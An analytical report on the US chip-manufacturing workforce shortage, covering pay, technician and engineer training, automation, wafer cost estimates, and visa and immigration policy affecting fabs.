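Amtec reports that chip manufacturing workers earned an average of $57.78 an hour in February 2026. This was 17% more than the average for computer and electronic products manufacturing and 55% more than the private-sector average. But fabs employ many engineers, so their average pay would be high even without a shortage.

Pay growth is better evidence of a shortage. Overall private-sector pay rose by 3.1% in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so pay in fabs would have to rise clearly faster than that to suggest one. Even then, the industry average could mislead, because it can rise without anyone getting a raise, such as when a company lays off lower-paid staff.

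*Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act*, a Brookings study by Erten and colleagues, reports that employment and wages in counties with chip plants began to rise about a year before President Biden signed the Act. Companies may have been competing for staff because they expected the subsidies. But this was in 2021 and 2022, before the industry's employment fell, so it is weak evidence about the labour market now.

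### Engineers are harder to find than technicians

In the employer survey for the 2026 study, 73% of companies reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48% for technicians and 33% for computer scientists. These are shares of employers, not vacancies, so a company with two vacancies may count as much as one with 2,000. Difficulty hiring can also result from poor pay rather than a shortage of workers. Companies that want public support have a reason to exaggerate, but that applies to technicians as well as engineers, so the 25-point difference between the two groups is better evidence than either percentage alone.

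Other evidence also suggests that engineers are in shorter supply than technicians. The shortfall estimated in 2022 included more engineers than technicians, and Eastland and Smillie report that CHIPS programmes have increased the number of technicians but barely increased the number of engineers. Karsten and Koslosky found that many graduates of a short technician course in Arizona were still looking for work after employers slowed their hiring.

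The two projections differ on the mix of engineers and technicians needed. Oxford Economics assumed that chip manufacturing employs five technicians for every two engineers, whereas McKinsey expects the industry to need more engineers than technicians. McKinsey's total includes design and materials jobs, but this explains only part of the difference. About 49,000 (26%) of its 189,000 jobs are outside manufacturing. Even if all of these were for engineers, manufacturing would still need about 67,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians, or nearly one engineer for every technician.

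Some of this may come from job titles, since a job called senior technician at one company can be called equipment engineer at another. But the mix of technicians and engineers affects how long the shortage would last. Technicians train faster, so a shortage made up mainly of them could shrink before the plants now under construction open. A shortage of engineers would last longer, especially as more than half of the engineers in Oxford Economics' shortfall would need a master's degree or a doctorate.

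### From missing workers to missing chips

TechEd Magazine reports that, according to the 2026 study, plants could open late and take longer to reach full production. Eastland and Smillie list TSMC's project in Arizona, Micron's in New York and Samsung's in Texas among those at risk. A headcount can't show how long such delays would last or how many fewer chips would be made.

Taken literally, McKinsey's figures mean that companies will find only a third of the additional people they need. If staffing ratios were fixed, two-thirds of the new capacity would stand idle. No company would finish a fab that it expected to leave mostly idle, so companies would raise pay, recruit from other industries, build more slowly or build in another country. Only building more slowly is likely to reduce the world's supply of chips, since a fab that moves to Taiwan might make just as many.

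The national totals also count all engineers equally, although yields depend heavily on experience. The projections may therefore overstate the number of missing workers while understating the effect of missing experience.

Most of the projected jobs have little connection with AI. The totals include jobs making chips for cars, weapons and household goods, as well as jobs at design offices and suppliers. Arizona, where TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, has a projected gap of 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians through 2030, according to Quinn. That is 8% of the national shortfall, but enough people to staff five fabs at Micron's minimum of 2,000 manufacturing employees each. Even a small part of that gap could slow TSMC's expansion if it included the people needed to start up a new line. Shortages at Micron's memory plants could also affect AI compute, but a shortage at a car-chip plant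 in Texas would have almost no effect on it.

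## Closing the gap: training, pay and automation

A community college can teach a future technician the basics in ten days. An engineer needs a four-year degree, plus one to two years of on-the-job training if new to the industry. Arizona therefore has a better chance of closing its projected gap of 4,200 technicians by 2030 than its gap of 5,900 engineers.

### Short courses for technicians

Quick Start, a ten-day course that Intel and TSMC developed with community colleges around Phoenix, opened for enrolment in March 2022 with Intel employees as instructors, according to Intel (2022). Arizona Job Connection's *Industrial Technology for Semiconductor (Quick Start Program)* lists electrical theory, hand tools, cleanroom rules, vacuum technology and troubleshooting among the subjects, so the 40-hour course can spend only a few hours on each. Arizona residents who finished it could get their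 $270 tuition back, according to Estrella Mountain Community College's *Complete EMCC's Semiconductor Technician Program & Get Reimbursed* (2022). More than 300 people were waiting for a place at another of the colleges, according to Chandler-Gilbert Community College's *The Chip Challenge*.

Karsten and Koslosky count more than 900 completions of Quick Start, but many graduates have had trouble finding work in the field. Of 240 former students who answered a survey, 31% had found such work, 58% were still looking and 8% were not looking, according to Entrepreneur. If the same share of all 900 found work in the field, Quick Start has supplied about 280 technicians. Graduates earned roughly $43,000 a year on average. The average Arizona technician earned nearly $30 an hour in 2022, or about $60,000 for 2,000 hours. Beginners earn less than the average, and the $43,000 may include graduates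 who took other kinds of work.

Short courses suit people who can't afford to stop working for two years. Hollenhorst (2024), in *Phoenix's semiconductor boom was supposed to change their lives, but did it?*, followed two Quick Start students, aged 28 and 45, who wanted new careers. Yu (2026), in *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms*, reports that a newer course at Rio Salado College in Tempe has attracted a 64-year-old schoolteacher, a software developer who had lost his job, and gig workers without degrees.

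The Rio Salado course is free and takes 12 weeks. Students first practise in virtual reality, then spend about 20 hours in Arizona State University's cleanrooms, and finally get a chance to interview with chipmakers. Only about a dozen people are taking it this autumn, so it can't yet show how many graduates will find jobs.

About 15 years ago, Intel required a two-year degree for its entry-level jobs in Arizona. Rio Salado designed the 12-week course after consulting Intel and TSMC, which suggests that chipmakers will now consider people with much less preparation. That widens the pool of applicants, but beginners still have to learn the rest of the job somewhere. A shorter course moves much of the teaching into the fab, where experienced technicians have to do it. The number of beginners a fab can absorb is roughly

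trainees per year = experienced technicians × share of their time spent teaching ÷ teaching time per trainee

The number of beginners a fab can train depends on how much time its experienced technicians can spend teaching. In a hypothetical fab, 200 experienced technicians each spend a tenth of their time teaching, and each beginner needs three months of an experienced technician's time. The fab can then train 80 people a year, however many graduates the local colleges send. A new site with few experienced technicians would face a lower limit than an established one. Cleanroom practice at college helps because it reduces the teaching each beginner needs at work.

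TSMC will need many more technicians than these two courses have produced. Pearl Chang Esau, a workforce consultant for the company, told Yu that its Arizona project should create 25,000 jobs over the next decade or so, half of them for locally hired technicians. That is about 1,250 technicians a year, while Quick Start has averaged a little over 200 completions a year since 2022. Colleges can add classes, but Karsten and Koslosky say that qualified instructors can earn far more in industry, new programmes wait a long time for official approval, and training equipment soon becomes obsolete.

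Equipment is the most expensive obstacle to training. Upgrading a university fab to work with 200-millimetre wafers costs about $80 million, plus $80 million a year afterwards. If 1,000 students a year used it, the annual cost would be $80,000 each, more than most technicians earn. Research projects can cover part of that cost. However, advanced fabs use larger, 300-millimetre wafers, and only one American university, in Albany, has a leading-edge training facility for them. Most students therefore have to practise on older machines or use an employer's.

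### Apprenticeships and degrees

An apprentice has a job from the first day, so the employer takes the risk that the work won't be there when the training ends. TSMC's apprenticeships in Arizona have separate tracks for equipment, process, facilities and manufacturing technicians. Intel's one-year apprenticeship for facilities technicians covers mechanical, electrical, vacuum and chemical systems. GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, runs a paid apprenticeship of about 18 months in Malta, New York, and a state grant pays for the college classes, according to McKinsey.

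Karsten and Koslosky call apprenticeships a mature and effective answer to the technician shortage, but they give no figures for how many apprentices finish or how long they stay. They report that a federally funded institute had helped develop 85 apprenticeship programmes in 17 states by 2024, but the number of programmes is a poor guide to the number of apprentices. A company may also be reluctant to spend a year training someone a rival can hire the following year.

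Colleges also offer longer courses. According to Northern Arizona University's *From burgers to (computer) chips*, students in one programme take four classes at Rio Salado, three at the university and a safety course at TSMC Arizona. The university classes include advanced mathematics and metrology, the measurement of very small features on wafers. The Maricopa colleges offer a two-year degree as well, according to Chamber Business News' *Maricopa Community Colleges helping to meet employment demands of semiconductor industry*.

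Karsten and Koslosky think longer programmes are better for technicians who will have to adapt when machines and processes change. A community college in Austin, Texas, has divided its degree into four credentials that each take about one to four months. Students can take a job after the first and return later, which makes enrolling less risky when the opening date of the nearest fab is uncertain.

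Training an engineer takes four years at university, and a doctorate usually takes five or six more. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics estimate that 26% of the jobs at risk of going unfilled require a master's degree or a doctorate.

A chipmaker can get more engineers without waiting for universities to train more, by hiring a larger share of existing graduates. The only delay is then the one to two years of training at work. Many graduates may be open to chip industry jobs. According to Quinn, 41.5% of recent American graduates were in jobs that didn't need a degree at the start of 2026, though that figure covers every subject and engineers usually do better. Employers have to interest students early, because many engineering students have chosen their internships and research projects by their third year. Quinn reports that few first- and second-year students in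 Arizona know much about the chip industry.

### When to start training

Colleges have to train people before a plant hires them, but the plant may open years late. Sixteen months after Quick Start opened, TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab, in a year when the chip market was weak. Karsten and Koslosky link the graduates' difficulties to slower hiring and to employers who told the colleges little about how many people they would soon need.

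In Ohio, the wait between training and work could be much longer. Intel planned to start making chips there in late 2025, so a two-year course that began in autumn 2023 would have looked well timed. The fab will now open in 2030 or 2031, about five years after those students would have graduated. Most of them will have found other careers by then, and those who still want to work for Intel will need to relearn much of the material.

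Quinn reports that short courses and apprenticeships can place 70% to 90% of their graduates when colleges tie them to employers' hiring. That is two to three times Quick Start's 31%, but that doesn't mean the teaching is better. A college that admits 20 students because a fab has 20 vacancies will place most of them even if the course is mediocre. The placement rate mainly measures how well the college matches its intake to demand, which requires employers to share their hiring plans.

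The following table works backwards from a fab opening in mid-2030. It assumes that a beginner who has taken a short course needs 12 to 18 months to become fully useful (the length of the Intel and GlobalFoundries apprenticeships), and that someone with a two-year degree needs six months.

| Route | Time in education | Learning at work | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Start | 10 days | 12–18 months | Early to mid-2029 |
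| Rio Salado course | 12 weeks | 12–18 months | Late 2028 to spring 2029 |
| Apprenticeship | Combined with work | 12–18 months | Early to mid-2029 |
| Two-year degree | 2 years | 6 months | Early 2028 |
| Bachelor's degree in engineering | 4 years | 1–2 years | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
| Doctorate, after a bachelor's degree | 5–6 years | Varies | Mid-2024 to mid-2025, or earlier |

A fab usually takes two to four years to build. A college that starts training technicians when construction begins can therefore finish in time, even with a two-year degree if construction takes at least two and a half years. By then it is too late to start educating engineers, so the company would have to recruit them from students partway through university, other industries or other countries. These deadlines are somewhat flexible, because a company adds machines over several years and doesn't need its whole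 staff on opening day.

On-the-job training also needs a working fab. Intel can train recruits at its existing Arizona plants, and TSMC can send its recruits to Taiwan, but Intel has no working fab in Ohio where recruits can practise.

Companies could solve much of the timing problem by hiring early. Hiring 500 technicians one year before a fab needs them, at $60,000 each, would cost $30 million in wages. That is 0.15% of the roughly $20 billion that each of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs was expected to cost. A company that expects to sell every chip should find this worth paying to reduce the risk of a late start. Intel had no reason to hire early in 2025, because it was slowing its Ohio project to wait for customers.

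### How much higher pay would cost

Labour accounts for less than 2% of the cost of processing a wafer, and equipment for well over two-thirds, according to TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025). The effect of a pay rise is easy to calculate:

increase in wafer cost = labour's share of the cost × pay rise

A 30% rise for everyone in the fab would therefore add less than 0.6% to the cost of a wafer.

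The share may be higher in a real American fab. The TechInsights comparison put Arizona's cost disadvantage at under 10%, but a reader noticed that the firm's own cost model showed a wafer cost more than twice as high. In *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact*, Hutcheson (2025) replied that the comparison used two hypothetical fabs of the same size, built at the same time with the same equipment, whereas TSMC has already written off much of the early cost of its Tainan fab.

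Labour's share of fab costs also depends on which workers are counted. Jones (2021), in *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited*, estimated that direct labour was only 0.1% of the cost of a wafer in Taiwan, and would stay under 1% even at American wages. But this excludes engineers, technicians, supervisors and managers, whom Jones counts separately and who together cost more than direct labour. Zuhair, in *TSMC's U.S. Expansion Crushes the Company's Chip Margins*, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis and names labour and depreciation as the two main reasons for TSMC's low American profit margins. Both costs per wafer should fall as TSMC's Arizona output grows, because the cost of staff and machines will be spread over more wafers.

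By a rough estimate, wages are about 4% of the cost of making a wafer. A fab with 2,000 manufacturing employees, Micron's minimum, would pay $231 million a year in wages if each employee worked 2,000 hours at the industry's average of $57.78 an hour. If the fab made 300,000 wafers a year, half the planned output of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, wages would be $770 a wafer. Those two fabs were to cost about $67,000 for each wafer of annual capacity, or $13,000 a wafer if TSMC spreads the cost over five years. If this depreciation is about 70% of the total cost, a wafer costs around $19,000, and $770 is 4% of that. The estimate combines figures from two companies and leaves out benefits, so it could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

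If pay makes up 4% of the cost of a wafer, a 30% pay rise would add 1.2% to that cost, or about $230. For a wafer that yields 34 accelerators, the rise would add about $7 to the cost of each one, and accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The rise would pay for itself if it prevented four days of lost production a year, because the machines cost almost as much when idle as when running.

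### Why companies may still not raise pay

A company that raises pay to attract new staff usually has to raise it for existing staff as well, which makes each extra worker much more expensive than the advertised salary:

cost of one extra worker = new salary + rise × existing staff ÷ extra workers hired

Suppose a fab employs 2,000 people at $100,000 a year and needs to offer 10% more to attract another 100. If existing staff get the same rise, each new hire costs $310,000 a year, made up of $110,000 in salary and $200,000 in rises for everyone else. The company would still gain if those 100 people kept a new production line running. If they would only lighten the existing staff's workload, managers might prefer to leave the posts empty and report a shortage. Signing bonuses avoid part of this cost, though long-serving employees may resent them.

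Chip companies also hire in booms and lay people off in slumps, and salaries are harder to cut than bonuses or overtime. TechInsights puts American labour costs at about three times Taiwan's, and a large pay rise in Phoenix might lead engineers at the same company in Hsinchu to ask for one.

A company that can afford a pay rise may not offer one. Micron's net income reached nearly $85 billion in its 2026 financial year, ten times the previous year's figure, but that October it was still in dispute with Taiwanese workers over pay and bonuses, according to *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars?* (Wilkins, 2026).

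The number of people who can start up an advanced production line is nearly fixed over the next year, so if every chipmaker offered 30% more pay, most of those people would just change employers or earn more in the same job. Over five years, higher pay would lead more students to choose the industry and fewer experienced people to leave it. Morales (2026), in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*, notes that only 3% of American engineering graduates enter chipmaking despite six-figure salaries. That doesn't prove pay is ineffective, because good engineers can earn six figures elsewhere too, and the effect of pay depends on how much more a fab offers than a software company or an aircraft maker.

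Some of the industry's disadvantages have little to do with pay. Karsten and Koslosky mention its reputation for layoffs, its lack of promotion routes for technical experts who don't want to manage people, and its slowness to offer flexible working. In an Insider interview carried by Entrepreneur, a Quick Start graduate at Intel said the 12-hour shifts were tough but the job was never boring. Keeping people can be worth more than recruiting them. A fab with 2,000 staff that cuts its annual turnover from 15% to 10% needs 100 fewer recruits a year, and the people it keeps already know the machines and can teach others.

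### Recruiting from similar industries

According to Quinn, Arizona could close its projected gap by recruiting about 5% of the engineers and 2% of the technicians who work in similar industries in the state, including aerospace, defence, electronics and equipment maintenance. Chipmakers would need to attract roughly one engineer in a hundred each year until 2030. The percentages imply a pool of about 118,000 engineers and 210,000 technicians.

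Hiring from other industries is probably the fastest way to find more engineers, since these recruits already have their degrees and would need only the one to two years of specialised training. A maintenance technician from an aircraft factory might need less, because many of the skills are the same. Karsten and Koslosky also point to military veterans, whom chipmakers have successfully recruited because of their technical training.

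Recruiting these workers would be harder than the small percentages make it look. Not everyone in the pool wants to move, and the best candidates are often the people their employers will pay most to keep. Those who did move would leave vacancies at defence and aerospace companies. Recruits from aerospace would also lack the experience that helps an engineer trace a defect to one of hundreds of manufacturing steps. They could fill most of the missing posts by 2030, but a new fab would still need people with chipmaking experience to lead them.

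### What fabs have already automated

Advanced fabs have automated most routine work. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry wafers between machines in sealed pods, software selects each pod's next machine, and the machine loads the right settings automatically. Jones finds that very few hours of direct labour remain. Replacing the last operators would therefore save little. The shortage is mainly of people who repair machines or work out why chips are failing.

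Software also makes many small adjustments that engineers once made by hand. After a machine processes a batch, a controller compares the measurement with the target and changes the setting for the next batch:

new setting = old setting − w × (measurement − target) ÷ effect of the setting

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much of an error the controller corrects. Suppose a machine should deposit a film 100 nanometres thick and adds 2 nanometres per second. If the film comes out at 104 nanometres and w is 0.5, the controller shortens the next run by one second. This corrects only half of the error, because some of the error may be random. The method works well when a machine drifts slowly, but the controller can't detect that a valve is about to fail or that someone has fitted the wrong part.

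Other software monitors the machines' sensors for unusual readings. The main difficulty is false alarms. In a fab that ran 100,000 processing steps a day, of which 10 went wrong, a system that caught 90% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of normal steps would produce about 109 alarms a day. About 100 of them would be false, and engineers would spend most of their time on those. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% could save a lot of this work, even if the system caught no more faults, because it would leave about 19 alarms a day, which a small team could investigate properly.

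Repairs remain largely manual. In an etching machine, parts such as the quartz rings in the chamber wear out. A technician must open the chamber, clean it, replace the parts and seal it again without leaving particles behind, and someone must then run test wafers before production can resume. In December 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robotic arm on a mobile cart that does some of the most delicate steps, such as tightening the bolts of vacuum seals. Lam promotes it mainly for its precision. A technician still has to bring the robot to the machine and oversee the work, so it may only slightly reduce the number of people needed.

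### AI tools for engineers

One of the few controlled comparisons of engineers and algorithms also comes from Lam. Kanarik and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, set up a game in which players adjusted the settings of a simulated etching process. Each experiment cost a set amount of virtual money, and the aim was to meet the specification at the lowest cost. Engineers did better at the start, when they could use their knowledge to find roughly the right settings, but algorithms did better near the end, when the settings needed fine adjustment within tight tolerances. Letting an experienced engineer begin and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with using engineers alone.

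This saving was measured in a simulation of one step, while a working process has hundreds of steps that affect one another. AI has also improved greatly since 2023. Newer models can reason about chemistry and machine logs, which the algorithms in the game couldn't do, so AI's weakness at the start may have shrunk or disappeared.

Evidence from working fabs is harder to find, because companies guard their data on yields and breakdowns. When chipmakers and equipment suppliers publish savings, they rarely describe the comparison well enough for outsiders to check it. In the 2026 workforce study that Quinn describes, 77% of industry respondents named automation and AI among the technology changes that would most influence their future need for workers. This figure reflects forecasts by employers, who may expect to need different workers rather than fewer.

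Software could help even if it saved engineers only a modest amount of time. If process engineers spend 40% of their time diagnosing faults and software halves that, each engineer gains 20% of the week, and the same team can do 25% more work. For a team of 1,000, that is equivalent to adding 250 engineers without waiting for new graduates. The gain in yield would be smaller if the team spends much of its time waiting for test wafers. AI that replaced engineers altogether would have a much larger effect, but people or machines would still have to do the physical repairs.

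### Help from the parent fab

A company can also bring in expertise remotely. During the pandemic, ASML's specialists used augmented-reality headsets to guide engineers at customers' fabs when they could not visit. Remote help should work especially well for TSMC, because its Arizona fab copies one in Tainan, where an engineer may have seen the same fault on the same machine. Phoenix is 15 hours behind Taiwan, so the specialists in Tainan are at work when a machine breaks down in Arizona at one in the morning.

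TSMC Arizona still relies largely on the company's engineering in Asia, according to Patel and colleagues. This means the company has to move fewer experts to Phoenix, but it adds to the work of engineers in Taiwan who are also starting up new fabs at home. Those engineers can often identify a fault from a machine's data, but a technician in Phoenix still has to open the chamber and fix it.

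## Immigration rules and workers sent from abroad

Chipmakers in the US depend on immigration in two ways. They hire foreign engineers for permanent jobs, often just after the engineers finish a degree at an American university. They also bring in experienced staff from abroad for a few months to install machines and start production. The two groups need different visas, so a reform that helps a company keep its engineers may not help it bring in people to install its machines.

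### Visas for permanent engineers

A foreign student who graduates from an American university can usually start work without a new visa. A scheme called optional practical training lets science and engineering graduates work in their field for up to 36 months. To stay longer, most need an H-1B visa, which an employer requests for a job that requires at least a bachelor's degree. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. More people apply than that, so the government selects applicants each March for jobs that start in October. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap.

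An H-1B normally lasts up to six years. After that, an engineer needs an employment-based green card, which gives permanent residence. The government issues about 140,000 of these a year, including green cards for workers' spouses and children, and generally limits people born in any one country to 7%, or about 9,800. If 200,000 people from one country were waiting, the last would wait about 20 years. Karsten and Koslosky write that Indian and Chinese applicants can wait for decades. Engineers born in Taiwan have a separate limit from those born in mainland China and usually wait far less.

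### Visas for visiting specialists

Three other visas matter more for installing equipment, and none of them has a yearly cap.

| Visa | Who can use it | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Managers and specialists who have worked for the same company abroad for at least a year | Up to 5 years for specialists, 7 for managers |
| E-2 | Managers and essential staff of a foreign investor who share its nationality, if their country has the right treaty or agreement with the US | 2 years at a time, renewable |
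| B-1 | Business visitors, including people who install or repair equipment bought from a foreign company | Usually up to 6 months |

Citizens of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can use all three. They can also visit without a visa for up to 90 days, for the same purposes as a B-1 visitor. The difficulty for these workers is qualifying under the rules, and some of the people who equip a fab qualify much more easily than others.

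When TSMC installs an etching machine from a Japanese supplier in the United States, the TSMC engineer who will qualify it can come on an L-1 or E-2 visa. The supplier's field engineer can come on a B-1 if the sales contract includes installation. But a Taiwanese pipefitter who connects the gas lines may have no suitable visa. An L-1 requires his employer to have an American branch, and a small contractor may not have one. The B-1 rules exclude hands-on building work, although they let a visitor supervise or train the people who do it. Since TSMC hires many separate contractors for each project, this gap affects it more than it would a company that uses its own staff.

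### How much the industry depends on foreign engineers

Workers born abroad made up 33% of the American semiconductor workforce in 2022, according to Karsten and Koslosky. They also cite CSET estimates from that year that 22% of the industry's engineers and software developers, 11% of its low-skilled technical workers and 9% of its managers were not US citizens.

Neither set of figures shows how many people depend on a temporary visa. The 33% includes immigrants who have become citizens, and the 22% includes people with green cards, who can stay even if the H-1B rules change. The share of engineers on temporary visas must therefore be below 22%, though it is probably higher among recent recruits.

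The dependence is greatest among people with advanced degrees, since foreign students earn about six in ten such degrees in the relevant fields. Karsten and Koslosky date that figure to 2024, but the page they cite is from October 2023, so the figure is probably for an earlier year.

Many of these graduates leave. Quinn reports a forecast in the 2026 McKinsey study that about 35% to 40% of master's and doctoral graduates will leave the US. If that means 35% to 40% of all graduates, and nearly all who leave are foreign, around 60% to 65% of the foreign graduates leave. If it means 35% to 40% of the foreign graduates, the country loses only 21% to 24% of all graduates. The lower reading fits better with National Science Foundation surveys, in which about seven in ten foreign students who earned science and engineering doctorates were still in the US five years later. Master's graduates may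 be more likely to leave than doctoral graduates.

Keeping more foreign graduates in the country would reduce the projected shortage of engineers but not end it. Oxford Economics estimates that 24,000 foreign graduates leave the country each year. If they all stayed and 38% of them worked as engineers, the economy would gain about 9,000 engineers a year. The share of engineering openings left unfilled would fall from 39% to about 25%, and the chip industry's shortfall of engineers by 2030 would fall from 27,300 to about 17,000.

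This dependence helps explain why participants at CSET's 2025 roundtable worried more about advanced-degree holders than about technicians. Companies see foreign nationals as the only short-term way to fill essential research and process-engineering jobs, according to a 2023 Commerce Department assessment that Karsten and Koslosky cite. Employers have a reason to take this view, since they gain from easier immigration. But they would also gain from public money for technician training, so their greater concern about advanced-degree holders is still some evidence that this shortage is more serious.

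One participant thought many foreign students treat graduate school as a path to citizenship, while American students with a bachelor's degree see little need for further study. If so, closing that path would mean fewer people earn advanced degrees and fewer stay afterwards. The effect would take years to reach fabs, because most students who have already started a doctorate would finish it.

Chip industry representatives asked Congress for easier high-skill immigration in 1999, citing the same shortages they cite today. American chip companies then grew a great deal without the reforms they wanted, though much of the manufacturing moved abroad.

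### The $100,000 fee

President Trump issued a proclamation in September 2025 that charged employers $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions. Before that, an employer typically paid $2,000 to $5,000. The fee applies to petitions for people who are outside the US and do not already have a valid H-1B, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee* (2025). It does not apply to renewals or to foreign students who change to an H-1B without leaving the country.

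That exemption protects how fabs hire most of their young foreign engineers. The fee is a bigger problem for a company that wants to hire an experienced process engineer from Singapore or Germany who has never worked for it, because an L-1 visa requires a year with the same company. The proclamation lets the government exempt whole industries, which could include chipmaking, in the national interest, but officials later said exceptions would be "extraordinarily rare".

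Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin, in Boston, struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, ruling that it was a tax Congress had not authorised. An appeals court refused in July to suspend his ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In September Trump extended the order imposing the fee for another year while appeals in both cases continued (Geo News, 2026, *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*). In mid-October the government still could not collect the fee.

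Few employers had paid the fee. The Congressional Research Service found that petitions for new workers from abroad fell by 91% at employers exempt from the H-1B cap during the fee's first eight months, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). This shows how strongly those employers react to a charge of that size, but they are mainly universities and research institutes, which have much less money than chipmakers. A university that cannot hire a foreign researcher may train fewer engineers later.

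A second fee, proposed by the Department of Homeland Security in August 2026, could matter more for fabs. Employers would pay $103,265 for each H-1B petition that counts towards the cap, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). The fee would also cover graduates already in the US, who are exempt from the 2025 fee. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that employers might then leave some of the 85,000 visas unused.

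A large chipmaker could afford the fee, which comes to about $17,000 a year for each engineer when spread over six years. Fees for 300 engineers would total $31 million, or about 0.15% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. The company might even get visas more easily, because it would no longer risk losing the lottery if other employers dropped out. But the fee would come to more than $50,000 a year for an engineer who left after two years, and small suppliers would struggle to pay it. Foreign students might also choose another country if they expected fewer American employers to sponsor them.

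### The new H-1B lottery

Since February 2026 the government has given better-paid applicants more entries in the H-1B lottery. It divides the pay for each occupation and area into four levels, and an applicant gets between one and four entries depending on the level. The Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* puts the lowest level at about the 17th percentile of local wages and the highest at about the 67th.

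The law firm Akin Gump estimated the chance of selection at 61% for the top level, 46% for the next and 31% for the one below, according to Particle's *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027*. At the same rate per entry, the lowest level would have a chance of about 15%. Everyone had a chance of roughly 30% under the old system. Optional practical training usually gives an engineer time to enter at least three lotteries, and the chance of winning at least one of n lotteries is

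P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance in a single lottery.

| Pay level | Entries | One lottery | Three lotteries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest | 4 | 61% | 94% |
| Second highest | 3 | 46% | 84% |
| Second lowest | 2 | 31% | 67% |
| Lowest | 1 | About 15% | 39% |

Under the old odds, an engineer had a 66% chance of being selected over three lotteries, whatever the salary. The new system therefore makes little difference to an engineer at the second-lowest wage level, but many recent graduates start at the lowest. A chipmaker can improve their odds by paying them enough to reach the next level, and since wages are a small part of the cost of a wafer, it can afford this for the people it most wants to keep. Engineers also tend to move up the levels as they gain experience.

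The odds in 2026 were probably better than these estimates, because applications fell significantly. There were still enough to fill the cap, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*. The Department of Labor has proposed raising the wage for the lowest level from about the 17th to the 34th percentile. If it raises the other levels too, as planned, an engineer on the same salary may get fewer lottery entries.

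### Layoffs and foreign engineers

Foreign engineers who lose their jobs now have 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the US, but the administration has proposed ending this grace period. The change would matter because chip companies often lay off staff in slumps. When Intel cut thousands of jobs in 2024 and 2025, its foreign engineers had two months to apply to TSMC or Micron. Without that time, experienced engineers might have to go home before a company with vacancies could hire them, and the US would lose experience that its new fabs lack.

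Trump also ordered agencies in September 2026 to look more closely at visa applications from employers that have laid off staff or plan to, IANS reports. Existing law does not automatically stop such companies from hiring H-1B workers. A large chipmaker can cut office jobs in one state while recruiting process engineers in another, so the order could slow its hiring even when the people it laid off could not do the vacant jobs.

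### The raid in Georgia

On 4 September 2025 immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. Most of the Koreans worked for LG or its subcontractors, and many had entered on B-1 visas or under the 90-day visa waiver. The authorities accused them of working illegally. Lawyers for some of them said their terms of entry allowed them to install specialised equipment.

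A charter plane took most of the Koreans home a week later. Soon after the raid, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, estimated that the loss of the specialists would delay the plant's opening by at least two to three months, though the final delay may have differed. Battery plants, like fabs, need visiting experts to install machines that few local workers have seen before, and losing a few hundred of these experts seems to have stopped progress for months.

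South Korea and the US then held talks on visas. At the first meeting, on 30 September, American officials confirmed that Korean companies could use the B-1 and the 90-day scheme for staff who install, service or repair equipment. The US embassy in Seoul also agreed to set up a desk for Korean investors. The talks clarified the existing rules but did not change the law. For years Korean companies had wanted their own quota of work visas, but a bill to create 15,000 a year had repeatedly failed to pass Congress before the raid.

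Clearer rules matter for AI because SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, plans to package the memory in Indiana. Its engineers can now show officials a statement that covers much of their work. But the statement does not let building work count as equipment installation, so contractors who lay pipes remain in a difficult position. Even with an embassy's assurances, a company may also hesitate to send people after seeing pictures of Korean workers in chains.

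The trade agreement that the US and Taiwan announced in January 2026 deals mainly with tariffs and $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies. During the negotiations, Reuters reported that Taiwan might also help train American workers. Such training would require Taiwanese experts to travel to the US, but only Congress can create a visa category or raise a visa cap. An executive trade agreement can do neither, so TSMC's contractors would still need to qualify under the existing rules.

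### The dispute over TSMC's visas

When TSMC asked for about 500 visas in 2023 for staff to help install equipment in Arizona, the pipefitters' union in Phoenix petitioned members of Congress to block them. The union argued that TSMC was blaming American workers for delays so it could bring in cheaper ones, and that Congress had passed the CHIPS Act to create American jobs. TSMC replied that the visitors would stay only temporarily and would not replace any of the 12,000 workers on site or reduce its American hiring.

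The union had some reason to worry about pay. Employers must pay H-1B workers at least the going rate for the job, but no such rule covers L-1 or E-2 workers. The California congressman Ro Khanna wanted the government to attach a similar condition to TSMC's subsidies. Quartz (2023) reported that he was "deeply disturbed" that TSMC was replacing union workers with non-union workers from Taiwan.

However, the evidence for replacement is weak. Quartz wrote that 25 workers from Taiwan had replaced 50 electricians who quit after a pay cut, but according to the report that Ars Technica summarised, the contractor had turned down those 25 workers. The 500 visitors were also few compared with the workforce on site.

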